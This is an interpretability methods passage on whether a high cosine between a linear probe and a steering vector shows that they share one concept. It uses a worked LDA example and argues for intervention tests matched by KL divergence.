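For topics such as coffee and chess, *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) used 200 pairs of contrasting sentences to build both steering vectors and linear probes. It added both to the residual stream, and Yao and colleagues note that it also compared the two by cosine. Suppose a study with this design finds a cosine of 0.8 for "coffee" at layer 16 of a model of width 4,096 and concludes that the probe and the steering vector represent the same concept.

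| Item | In the study | What the report should add |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Two lists of 4,096 numbers | One is a readout, the other a displacement |
| Reading point | Residual stream, layer 16 | Token positions, and whether both vectors use the same texts |
| Inner product | Identity, unstated | A reason for using it to turn the probe into a displacement |
| Procedure | Mean difference; fitted probe | The probe's penalty and when training stopped |
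| Conclusion | Same concept | Separate tests of detection and steering |

The choice of texts can greatly affect how directions compare. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker first fitted directions to full reviews but steered on shortened reviews followed by a fixed phrase. A direction near the best probe steered 76 to 100 per cent as strongly as the mean difference. When they also fitted the directions to the steering prompts, it steered 22 to 54 per cent as strongly.

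The cosine of 0.8 may also come from the fitting procedure, because a strong ridge penalty or early stopping can turn a probe towards the mean difference for any concept. The study should therefore report the cosine for a range of penalties. It should also measure the probe's accuracy on new sentences, since a probe of this width can fit 400 training sentences perfectly even with random labels.

A low cosine would be just as hard to interpret. Suppose the mean difference is δ = (1, 0) and the covariance Σ within each class has rows (10, 3) and (3, 1). The LDA readout is β = Σ⁻¹δ = (1, −3), and its Euclidean cosine with δ is only 0.32. But multiplying β by Σ, which converts the readout into a displacement, gives exactly δ. Sadeghi and Becker found cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 between directions near the best probe and the mean difference, and note that the same conversion links the LDA readout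 to δ.

Replacing the Euclidean cosine with this conversion doesn't rescue the conclusion. For LDA, the converted readout equals δ for any labels, including meaningless ones. For another probe β, the cosine between Σβ and δ under the inner product Σ⁻¹ is

βᵀδ / √(βᵀΣβ · δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

This number is invariant. It equals the probe's signal-to-noise ratio divided by the highest ratio that any linear readout can reach on the same data. It therefore measures how well the probe separates the two sets of sentences, but not the effect of adding either vector to the model.

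Only an intervention can test that. At a fixed KL divergence on unrelated text, Sadeghi and Becker's direction near the best truthfulness probe steered only 21 to 64 per cent as strongly as the mean difference. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that some directions that detect a concept suppress it when added to the model. The study should therefore add β, Σβ, δ, −δ and a random vector on new prompts, each scaled to give the same KL divergence, and count how often the output mentions coffee and other topics.

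Both vectors could increase mentions of coffee without the model using a single internal variable for coffee. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that successful steering identifies a way to control the output, but that the intervention may mix several concepts or bypass the model's usual computation. If the tests succeed, researchers can conclude that at layer 16 of this checkpoint, the probe detects sentences about coffee and adding the steering vector makes the model mention coffee more often. They can report the cosine of 0.8 as a Euclidean measurement in the released coordinates, along with the penalty used to fit the probe. To claim that both vectors act on the same variable, they would also have to show that the model relies on that variable when it processes ordinary text.
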